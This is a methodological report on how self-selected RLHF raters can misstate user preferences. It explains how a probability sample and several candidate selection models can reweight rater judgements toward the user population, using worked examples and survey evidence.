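# Correcting self-selected raters' preferences toward the user population with a probability sample and several selection models

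## Why self-selected raters can misstate what users prefer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A rater reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, sometimes millions, and adjust the model until it tends to write what raters would pick. The aim is a model that suits its users, but the raters are not a random sample of those users. They are contractors, crowd workers and volunteers who chose to take part. If their reasons for taking part are related to what they like to read, the trained model will be skewed toward their tastes.

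Survey statisticians have long dealt with people who choose whether to answer a questionnaire, and they often correct for this by giving some respondents more weight than others. In July 2023, Wang, Yang and Kim proposed a weighting method that pairs the volunteers with a random sample of the population. Nobody appears to have published an application of it to preference data, though RLHF has almost the same problem.

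### From comparisons to a reward model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the process into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model that can answer users' questions. Raters then compare responses, and the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

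The fitting step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If the two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. The developer trains the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

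Suppose many raters see the same pair and a share $p$ pick the longer response. The average loss is smallest when the longer response's score minus the shorter one's equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the raters split evenly, this gap is zero and the last step of training doesn't reward length. If 75% pick the longer response, the gap is 1.10 and that step pushes the language model towards longer responses. The formula doesn't account for who the raters were, so if users would pick the longer response more or less often than the raters did, the scores misstate what users prefer.

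Two newer practices have only a limited effect on this problem. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimisation, but its loss has the same Bradley–Terry form. Developers also use language models to make some of the comparisons. The balance between human and machine judgements used to train the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

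### Who does the comparing

For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what five companies have published about their training, OpenAI screened applicants largely on how well their rankings and flagging of sensitive content agreed with its own researchers' judgements. The audit also reports that 53% of the contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

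Those percentages also come from self-selected respondents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an article that shares its main title with Lambert's book, points out that the survey was voluntary and anonymous. OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 19 replies to a satisfaction survey sent with that one. In the company's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 labelers who answered an optional questionnaire were also self-selected, and they were more likely to be White and American.

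Anthropic screened crowd workers less strictly in 2022, according to Chalkidis. It recruited workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the most prolific without filtering on agreement. Later it added people from Upwork. All of the raters lived in the United States, 68% were White and roughly 80% were 45 or younger. Workers on such a marketplace choose their tasks, so people who enjoy arguing with a chatbot, or who find the pay worthwhile, presumably do more of this work. Keeping the most prolific workers would strengthen that effect.

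Self-selection is even more obvious among unpaid volunteers. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, invited anyone to compare pairs of anonymous models in Danish and analysed 477 responses. They advertised mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. The demographic details that some volunteers chose to give suggest a bias towards young men who work in AI, roughly as one would expect from the advertising.

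Some raters are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Lambert describes these buttons and notes that some products use the clicks for training and others only for evaluation, but gives no figures on who clicks. These raters belong to the user population, but they presumably click when an answer pleases or annoys them more than usual. If so, their clicks would misrepresent the many users who read the answer and moved on.

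It is hard to say how far this describes current practice. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and whether judgements made in such a workplace carry over to users remains an open question. Chalkidis found no information in the companies' newer documentation about how they hire raters or who those raters are.

### What weighting can repair, and what it cannot

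Any correction must start from a user population, the defined set of people whose preferences the trained model should reflect. The people who chose to take part form the volunteer sample, or sample B. Each member of the population had some chance of ending up in this sample, called the selection probability or propensity, but that chance is unknown. In a probability sample, or sample A, a researcher draws people at random from the population and so knows every person's chance of inclusion.

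If somebody did know the volunteers' selection probabilities, the rest would be easy. Each volunteer would count with an inverse-probability weight, one divided by the selection probability. A volunteer who had a 0.1 chance of taking part stands for ten users, and one who had a 0.25 chance stands for four. Write $y_i = 1$ if volunteer $i$ prefers the longer answer and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, and write $\pi_i$ for the selection probability. The estimated share of users who prefer the longer answer is then

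$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in B} 1/\pi_i}.$$

In practice an analyst has to estimate the $\pi_i$, usually from covariates (recorded traits such as age or frequency of use). Whether this works depends on why people are absent. Preferences are missing at random if selection depends only on the recorded covariates, so that among people of the same age and frequency of use, those who like long answers are no more likely to volunteer than those who like short ones. Despite the name, the volunteers as a whole may still look nothing like the population. Preferences are missing not at random if selection depends on the preference itself even among people with the same covariates.

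An invented population shows how much hangs on the difference. It has 10,000 users, half of them occasional and half frequent. The longer of two answers appeals to 40% of the occasional users and 60% of the frequent ones, so to 50% overall. People who prefer the longer answer volunteer with probability 0.3, and everyone else with probability 0.1, however often they use the model. On average that produces 2,000 volunteers:

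| | Users | Users who prefer the longer answer | Volunteers who prefer it | Volunteers who do not | Share among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 600 | 300 | 66.7% |
| Frequent | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 900 | 200 | 81.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 1,500 | 500 | 75.0% |

The volunteers report 75%, but the true share is 50%. Only 900 of the 2,000 volunteers are occasional users, so an analyst who knows that half of all users are occasional will give them more weight. Each occasional volunteer then represents 5,000/900, or about 5.6 users, and each frequent one 5,000/1,100, or about 4.5. The weighted share is the average of the two groups' shares, 66.7% and 81.8%, which is 74.2%. The correction removes less than one of the 25 percentage points of error. In a reward model, the score gap for this pair would fall from 1.10 to 1.06, but the correct gap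 is zero.

Weighting by frequency does so little because frequency was not what led users to volunteer. If it had been, the same weighting would have removed the error completely. For example, if occasional users volunteered with probability 0.1 and frequent users with probability 0.3, whatever they preferred, the volunteers would be 500 occasional users, of whom 200 prefer the longer answer, and 1,500 frequent users, of whom 900 do. The raw share would be 55%, and weighting by frequency would correct it to exactly 50%.

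An analyst cannot tell from the volunteers' data alone which of these situations holds. In the population where weighting fails, the weighted sample matches the users exactly on frequency of use, so it passes the obvious check. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way only makes the estimate more precise around 75%. The correct weights are 1/0.3 for volunteers who prefer the longer answer and 1/0.1 for the rest, so that each group represents 5,000 users. Finding these weights requires some information about preferences from outside the volunteer sample.

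The three-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and nobody has published a measured value for a real pool of raters. There is better evidence that selection can depend on the preference itself. When OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT, it favored those who agreed with the researchers' own rankings, so it selected raters partly on what they prefer. Adjusting for the contractors' ages and countries probably wouldn't correct for that.

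### Evidence that the choice of raters matters

The invented population assumes that users disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides data on how much they do. In late 2023, 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, conversed with 21 language models. The models are long out of date, but the dataset links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater, which most preference data lack. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant couldn't see.

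The researchers used these ratings to simulate a small group choosing a model for everyone. They drew participants at random and imposed the model that the group rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited other people, by its mean rating and by how often people chose it over the others on screen. The groups had either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample that roughly mirrored the national census, or 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 and older.

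Smaller groups more often picked a model that served the population worse. In the United States, a group of 100 men also chose worse for the population than 100 people from the full sample did. A group of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population than a representative group did, but non-white participants fared worse. A choice can therefore be good for the population on average and still be worse for a minority. Reweighting raters to match the population doesn't correct this, because it targets the average.

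Even with a perfectly weighted sample, any single model chosen would still have left most people preferring another. When the most popular model in the US sample was shown with three others picked at random, it was people's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Model rankings also changed with the sample. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people left the top ten models nearly tied, and *PRISM-X*, the follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports only 60 original participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. The seat-of-power results are more reliable because they rest on many repeated draws.

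Who takes part also affects what the conversations are about. PRISM sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted a person's choice. After controlling for the instructions participants had received, 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. When raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, a skewed pool skews the prompts as well as the ratings. Topic does not explain all the disagreement, because people still differed when their prompts meant the same thing.

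PRISM is not a probability sample, even in its "representative" parts. For those, the researchers recruited about 300 people each in Britain and the United States from the paid-research site Prolific, matching the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Matching helps if preferences are missing at random given those three covariates. It does not correct for whatever leads people to sign up for online studies, and Kirk and colleagues concede that their crowd workers' incentives may differ from those of the wider public.

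Later data mostly show change over time. *PRISM-X* invited the original participants back in September 2025, and 530 returned. Among them, daily use of language models had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Anyone who weights raters by frequency of use therefore needs a recent population figure, since one from two years earlier could be off by a factor of six. Stated wishes changed far less. 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still held, although nearly half edited the text. Those who returned resembled the original group on most recorded traits, though they were somewhat older. However, almost two thirds did not return, and people whose views had shifted may have been among them.

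The follow-up also provides evidence on answer length, which this report uses as an example. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. A model the team trained on the pooled PRISM preferences wrote longer first responses than the untrained version (355 characters against 306), so training seems to amplify what raters reward. Evidence also comes from other recent collections, including HUMAINE, which reports differences by age, and Community Alignment, which has 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries.

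Wang, Yang and Kim's method adds a probability sample that records the same preference and lets an analyst propose several models of who volunteers, including some in which volunteering depends on the preference itself. If one of those models is correct, the resulting weights should remove the selection bias that weighting by frequency of use barely reduced.

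## Choosing the user population and drawing the probability sample

A team has to decide whose preferences the model should reflect before it can draw a sample, but machine learning teams often leave this open. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course on applying survey methods to training data, ask what the target population for labelling is but give no general answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users. Developers who follow this advice still have to decide who counts as a user.

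### Current users, future users or the whole public

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% use chatbots. The share is 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those 65 and older. By income, it is 66% in upper-income families and 41% in lower-income ones. Current users are therefore younger and richer than the public.

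Future users are harder to identify. Among people who don't use chatbots, 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If all of them did and nobody stopped, newcomers would make up about 18% of US users a year later. Suppose that newcomers to the invented population of 10,000 users resemble its occasional users, 40% of whom prefer the longer of two answers. Adding them would lower the true share who prefer the longer answer only from 50% to 48.2%. Whether to include future users could matter more over several years. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* shows use among people 65 and older rising from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026.

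The reason to include everyone is that some people read machine-written answers without ever opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than use chatbots. A company training a model for a search page has good reason to include these readers. For a chatbot with paying customers, current users are the more natural choice.

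### One vote per person or per conversation

Some people use a chatbot far more than others. Suppose that occasional users in the invented population hold two conversations a month and frequent users hold 18:

| | Users | Conversations per user | All conversations | Share who prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Frequent | 5,000 | 18 | 90,000 | 60% |

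The correct score gap in the reward model depends on whether the target population is people or conversations. If each person gets one vote, 50% prefer the longer answer and the gap is zero. If each conversation gets one vote, frequent users cast nine tenths of the votes, so the share preferring the longer answer rises to 58% and the gap to 0.32.

The same sample can serve either. Write $d_i$ for one divided by person $i$'s known chance of inclusion, $c_i$ for that person's number of conversations, and $y_i = 1$ if they prefer the longer answer. The share by conversation is

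$$\hat{p}_{\text{conv}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} d_i c_i y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} d_i c_i},$$

and setting every $c_i$ to 1 gives the share by person. Switching targets after the draw does cost precision. If an analyst draws 1,000 people with equal chances and then weights them by conversations, the 500 occasional users hardly count, and the result is about as precise as one from 610 people.

Usage is uneven enough for this to matter. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Gottfried and colleagues report that men and women in the US are about equally likely to use chatbots, but that 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. Giving each conversation one vote would thus give extra weight to young people and men. For some subjects the imbalance is extreme.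 *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. The choice between messages and conversations also matters, since OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* notes that sampling messages uniformly, instead of picking one message from each sampled conversation, changed some of the shares it reports.

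Giving each conversation one vote suits a developer who wants the average answer to please the person who receives it. But people who like the model's answers will probably use it more, which gives them more votes in the next round of training. Giving each person one vote avoids this feedback loop, and we use that rule for the invented population from here on.

### Countries and languages

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. An English-language sample of Americans therefore poorly represents the users of a global product.

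Evidence from elsewhere is thinner and mostly comes from volunteers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's study, recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowd-work site Clickworker. They uploaded 202,590 conversations. The conversations show in detail how these people use ChatGPT, but nobody knows what chance any user in those countries had of taking part.

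The choice of countries also determines which existing raters an analyst can keep. Only 17% of the InstructGPT contractors who reported their demographics to OpenAI were American. If the target population is American users, most of the others presumably fall outside it, and weighting can't change that. If the target is all users and nobody in Brazil rated anything, weighting can't supply Brazilian users' preferences. A developer that wants to cover users worldwide may do better to draw a separate probability sample in each large market than a single sample across all of them.

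### An account list or a national panel

A researcher needs a sampling frame, which is a list from which to draw people at random. A developer already has one in its accounts. Chatterji and colleagues worked from OpenAI's records, which hold each user's first use, country of registration, subscription plan, daily number of messages and stated age in bands of five to seven years. Such a list is also a register, because it gives the same covariates for everyone in the population. It records an exact count of how often each person uses the product, which people report badly from memory.

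The register lacks some information that a survey could collect well. OpenAI doesn't collect gender, so it guesses it from first names, and it infers rough location from internet addresses. It has ages only for people who stated them. The list of individual accounts also leaves out workplace accounts, so OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

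Chatterji and colleagues also excluded messages from users who had opted out of having them used for training, people under 18, anyone not logged in, and accounts that were banned or deactivated. Opting out is a form of self-selection, and people who guard their privacy may well want different answers. A preference survey asks for fresh consent, so a developer could reasonably invite users who opted out, even though it must not read their chats.

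Some people have two accounts, so Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of accounts to somewhat exceed the number of people. A person with two accounts is about twice as likely to enter the sample, so an analyst should ask respondents how many accounts they have and halve the weight of anyone with two. This isn't necessary when each conversation gets one vote, because each conversation belongs to only one account.

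The problem is much worse without logins. *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations, identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, which also removed 677,000 conversations. It describes this method as far less reliable than logins and cookies.

Privacy limits what an analyst can do with the register. When Chatterji and colleagues linked accounts to occupations, they used a "data clean room", a system that let them run approved calculations without seeing individual records and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If every covariate is a category, a selection model needs only a table of counts from the register, but the cells shrink quickly as categories are combined. Two levels of use, six age bands and 20 countries make 240 cells. With 10,000 users, that averages about 42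 people per cell, so the analyst would have to merge many cells. This is much less of a problem for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The alternative is a probability panel, a standing group of people that a survey organization recruited at random. Pew draws a random sample of US postal addresses from a list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each address an invitation for the adult with the next birthday. It then draws the sample for each survey from the people who joined. Of the 5,119 adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 2,605 used chatbots and 2,502 did not. A panel like this covers the users of every company's products, as well as likely newcomers and people who only read search summaries.

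The census provides population figures for age and education, but nobody has a list of every American who uses a chatbot and how often. An analyst would have to estimate the number of users and their frequency of use from the panel, with sampling error. A national panel also covers only one country, and Pew interviews only in English and Spanish.

The account list is the better sampling frame for the current users of a single product, mainly because of the register. If the target population also includes people without an account, the sample has to come from a panel or something similar.

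### What a "representative" quota sample gives up

Many samples described as representative come from neither source. A company takes volunteers from an opt-in panel until it has the right number of men and women, young and old, and so on. This is a quota sample, as were PRISM's census-matched samples. Opt-in panels find members through advertisements, loyalty-program lists and professional associations, as Gallup explains, and most also let people sign up uninvited. Eckman and colleagues note that crowd-work platforms recruit in much the same way.

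The word "representative" adds to the confusion. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey researchers use it for data that match the population's proportions, whereas the ideal in machine learning is often an equal number of examples of each kind. They also say that machine learning researchers typically don't correct unrepresentative samples.

In a quota sample, people's chances of inclusion are unknown, so $d_i$ can't be calculated and the usual margin of error has no basis. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as calling such a margin "misleading" and advising against claims that these samples are representative. In the invented population where people who like long answers are three times as likely to volunteer, a company could fill a quota of 500 occasional and 500 frequent users, and on average 74.2% of them would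 prefer the longer answer. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 2.7 points, but that average is 24 points from the true value.

Tests against known facts mostly favor probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared weighted answers from three probability panels and three opt-in sources with high-quality government data on 28 variables, such as voting, health and family situation. The opt-in samples had twice the average error of the probability panels. But Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 Pew comparison in which one opt-in sample had an average error of 5.8 points, while Pew's own probability panel had 7.8.

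Probability panels can be biased too. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2025) found a median relative bias of 12.7% in such panels' health estimates, enough to turn a true 20% into about 22.5% or 17.5%. The bias was 23.6% for disabilities and 2.24% for treatment by a doctor. There is no official statistic for how many people prefer longer answers, so an analyst can't tell whether a panel's estimate of that share has a large bias, as for disabilities, or a small one, as for treatment by a doctor.

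Weighting may not repair the quota sample. In *Estimation Methods for Nonprobability Samples with a Companion Probability Sample*, Yang, Ganesh and colleagues tested five ways of weighting 33,331 opt-in respondents to a 2016 allergy survey, which also had 7,218 respondents from a probability panel. About half of the weighted estimates fell outside the probability sample's 95% intervals. In the probability sample, 21.6% had ever had a food allergy, but four of the methods gave estimates between 27.5% and 28.6%.

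The fifth method gave 21.7%, because its weights were built using the probability sample's answers about food allergy. The same weights gave an estimate of 12.2% for medication allergies, against 15.8% in the probability sample. This result concerns allergies rather than preferences, but it suggests why sample A has to record the preference itself, and why weights that correct the estimate for one question may not correct it for another.

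### Machine-written answers

A newer problem with opt-in sources is that some respondents may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people on seven platforms, to AI agents, and to 211 people in person. They flagged anyone who failed at least one of five tests, which was 2.4% of respondents in person, 6% on Prolific, 14.3% on Clickworker and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform rates are rough because each platform had only 76 to 205 respondents, and some of those flagged may have been humans who pasted text.

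Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that evaded detection and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. The figures from Zhang and colleagues fit the reply's argument for Prolific but hardly for Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

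Humans who get help from a chatbot are a separate problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better and clicks on its choice records the chatbot's preference. If 10% of answers were produced this way and all favored the longer response, a true 50% preference for the longer response would appear as 55%.

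Preference surveys are hard to protect from AI agents. The most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues analyzed how people type, but choosing between two responses takes no typing, so the survey would also need an open-ended question. Random recruitment helps too, because nobody can enroll a thousand agents in a panel that invites people by post. However, a panel member can still give the task to a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test Pew's panel or an account list.

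### How many people to ask

If $n$ people answer and a share $p$ prefer the longer response, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is one half, and halving it takes four times as many people. The last column gives the margin in terms of the reward model's score gap.

| People who answer | Margin for a share near 50% | Margin for the score gap |
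|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±0.40 |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±0.12 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | ±0.08 |

In the invented population, the volunteers' ratings give a gap of 1.10 when it should be zero. That error is so large that a probability sample of only 400 people would reveal it, but detecting a smaller bias requires a larger sample. To get 1,000 respondents when 40% of people reply, the developer has to invite 2,500.

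These figures assume that everyone counts equally, but weighting makes real samples less precise. The formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for the 5,119 respondents of Gottfried and colleagues, but the reported margin is 1.6, about what 3,750 equally weighted people would give. Margins are larger for subgroups, such as 4.3 points for the 723 adults under 30.

The margin of error for each comparison depends on how many people rate it. If 1,000 respondents each rate a tenth of the comparisons, every comparison gets 100 ratings and a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. One hundred ratings is still far more than is typical in machine learning, where about three people usually label each item, according to Eckman and colleagues. Three ratings are too few to tell whether 50% or 75% of users prefer a response.

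### When people refuse

A researcher controls who receives an invitation but not who accepts it. In Pew's panel, 12% of those invited answered the recruitment survey, and 74% of the people then asked to join agreed. Of those, 40% were still active when the survey by Gottfried and colleagues began, and 87% of the members sampled for it responded. The product of these four rates is about 3%.

A person's chance of appearing in sample A is therefore the known chance of being invited times the unknown chance of accepting, which works just like a volunteer's selection probability. Suppose a developer invites 2,500 of the invented users at random, 1,250 of whom prefer the longer answer. If 44% of these reply and 36% of the others do, the sample has 550 people who prefer the longer answer and 450 who don't. The share is 55%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points that doesn't cover the true 50%. Weighting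 the volunteers to match this sample would adjust them toward the wrong target, though 55% is still much better than the volunteers' 75%.

The bias depends on how differently the two groups respond. If both replied at 3%, the sample would be small but unbiased. A low response rate does allow a larger bias, however. If 87% of a random sample replied, a true share of 50% for the longer answer would appear as at most 57.5%, even if every refuser preferred the shorter one, whereas at 3% there is practically no such limit.

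Pew adjusts for refusals by weighting on age, education, party, frequency of internet use and volunteer work, which presumably helps correct for the kind of person who joins panels. A developer could add frequency of chatbot use from its user register. Such weights work only if responses are missing at random given these covariates. Wang, Yang and Kim's method lets the decision to become a rater depend on the preference itself, but the analyst must still assume that replying to the survey does not depend on it.

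Better fieldwork makes the assumption easier to believe. Pew pays members between $5 and $15, more for groups that are harder to reach, sends reminders, and telephones some members. An invitation that doesn't mention chatbots might keep enthusiasts from replying at a higher rate than others. The developer could also randomly pick 150 of the 1,500 people who didn't reply and pursue them with calls and higher payments. On average, 70 of them would prefer the longer answer. If all 150 answered, each would count for ten nonrespondents, and the estimate would return to (550 + 700)/2,500, or 50%. Some will refuse again, but the answers from those who reply would at least show whether reluctant users differ from willing ones.

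## Writing several models of who becomes a rater

The random sample shows what users prefer, but only on the comparisons its members answer. To reuse the raters' much larger collection of judgements, an analyst needs to estimate each rater's selection probability. In *Multiple bias-calibration for adjusting selection bias of non-probability samples using data integration* (Wang, Yang and Kim, 2023), the analyst writes several formulas for this probability, called candidate selection models, and fits each of them. One of the models has to be correct, but the analyst doesn't need to know which.

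### Fitting a candidate to the register

The simplest candidate is a logistic model that uses only covariates. With two covariates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} = \phi_0 + \phi_1 x_{1i} + \phi_2 x_{2i}.$$

$\pi_i$ stays between 0 and 1 for any values of the three $\phi$s. This candidate assumes that preferences are missing at random. The analyst adds the preference $y_i$ to the formula to let volunteering depend on it. In their main simulation, Wang and colleagues use one candidate with $x_1$ and $x_2$, one with $x_1$ and $y$, and one with $x_2$ and $y$.

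They find the $\phi$s of candidate $k$ by solving

$$\sum_{i \in B} \frac{x_i}{\pi_k(x_i, y_i; \phi_k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

The left side is a total over the raters, each with an inverse-probability weight, and the right side is the register's total for all $N$ users. If $x$ marks frequent users, for example, the weighted count of frequent users among the raters must equal the number in the population. Preferences appear only on the left, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the other users prefer.

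Each covariate gives one equation, so the two covariates in the simulation give two, but each candidate there has three unknowns. The usual remedy is to add a constant to $x_i$, so that the weights must also add up to $N$. With $p$ covariates and a constant there are $p+1$ equations. A candidate with a constant, all $p$ covariates and the preference has $p+2$ unknowns, so a candidate that includes the preference must usually leave out a covariate.

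The invented population of 10,000 users shows what this can achieve. People who prefer the longer answer volunteer with probability 0.3 and everyone else with probability 0.1, which on average gives these raters:

| | Raters who prefer the shorter answer | Raters who prefer the longer answer | Users in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 300 | 600 | 5,000 |
| Frequent | 200 | 900 | 5,000 |

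Take a candidate in which selection depends only on the preference, so that it leaves out frequency of use. Let $u$ be the weight of a rater who prefers the shorter answer and $v$ the weight of one who prefers the longer. The equations are

$$300u + 600v = 5{,}000, \qquad 200u + 900v = 5{,}000,$$

and the solution is $u = 10$ and $v = 3.33$. The selection probabilities are therefore 0.1 and 0.3, which is correct. The weighted raters represent 5,000 users on each side, so the estimated share is 50%, whereas weighting by frequency of use gave 74.2%.

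This calculation used no answers from the probability sample. Its only evidence is that 22% of frequent users and 18% of occasional users became raters. The candidate model assumes that this whole difference arises because frequent users like long answers more, and it uses that assumption in place of outside information about preferences.

The estimate is imprecise because it relies on a difference of only four percentage points. If each user decides independently whether to volunteer, the numbers in the table will vary by chance, and the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample of 1,000 people. The margin would shrink to about 1.1 points if the population and the pool of raters were 100 times as large. Wang and colleagues treat this error as negligible because they assume that volunteers are a sizable part of the population, about 40% in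 their simulations. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT were a far smaller share of the user population.

### What leaving out a covariate assumes

Suppose instead that only frequency of use matters, and that occasional users volunteer with probability 0.1 and frequent users with probability 0.2. The raters are then 300 occasional users who prefer the shorter answer and 200 who prefer the longer, along with 400 and 600 frequent users. The same preference-only candidate requires

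$$300u + 200v = 5{,}000, \qquad 400u + 600v = 5{,}000,$$

which gives $u = 20$ and $v = -5$. A weight of −5 means a selection probability of −0.2, which is impossible. No logistic model can produce it, so the equations have no solution, and the analyst should drop the candidate. Software that settles for the nearest fit is dangerous here. If it minimizes the squared gaps to the two totals, it stops at $v = 1$ and $u = 12.8$ and puts the share who prefer the longer answer at 8.2%. The unweighted raters, at 53.3%, were much closer to the truth.

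Other wrong candidates show no such sign of error. If frequent users volunteer with probability 0.12 instead of 0.2, the solution is $u = 13.3$ and $v = 5$. The implied probabilities of 0.075 and 0.2 look reasonable, and the weighted raters match the register exactly. But the weighted estimate is 28%, while the true share is 50% and the unweighted estimate is 50.9%.

The candidate that includes only frequency of use also matches the register exactly, and in this last population it gives the correct 50%. The register therefore can't show which candidate is right. The probability sample can help, since 1,000 random users would almost certainly give an estimate closer to 50% than to 28% or 74.2%.

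*Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) calls the omitted covariate a shadow variable. A shadow variable is related to the outcome, but once the outcome and the other covariates are known, it is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. In the paper's example, teachers' assessments are missing for some children, and parents' assessments serve as the shadow variable. Confusingly, other statisticians call it an instrument, a word this article uses for a variable related to who responds but not to the outcome.

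A covariate unrelated to the preference is useless for this purpose. If half of the occasional users and half of the frequent users preferred the longer answer, each group would supply 250 raters who prefer the shorter answer and 750 who prefer the longer. Both equations would then be $250u + 750v = 5{,}000$. Weights of $u = 10$ and $v = 3.33$ solve them and imply that 50% of users prefer the longer answer, but weights of $u = 5$ and $v = 5$ also solve them and imply 75%.

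Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, prove that a valid instrument is enough to determine the selection model if the logistic formula and a model of the raters' outcomes are both correct. They apply their method to a survey of moods in Spain during the COVID-19 pandemic. They cite evidence that people in a good mood are more willing to take part, so selection into the survey probably depends on mood, which is what it measures.

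No calculation can confirm that the omitted covariate, which serves as the instrument, has no effect of its own on selection. Lee, Morikawa and Kim (2026), in *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random*, write that this restriction "must be justified substantively", and their simulations show the errors that result when it is false. In one simulation, selection depends only on covariates, including the supposed instrument, and the unadjusted volunteer average is 0.43 too high. Weighting on all the covariates removes almost all of this error, but the methods that rely on the instrument give an average about 0.31 too low. When selection depends on both the outcome and the supposed instrument, neither approach helps much. The average is 0.49 too low without adjustment, about 0.46 too low with the instrument-based methods, and 0.56 too low after weighting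 on the covariates.

A good reason to write several candidate models is that each can omit a variable that affects who becomes a rater. A model that includes the preference but omits a covariate can't represent selection on all the covariates, and a covariates-only model can't represent selection on the preference. A set that contains both models covers either case, but not selection that depends on both the preference and every covariate.

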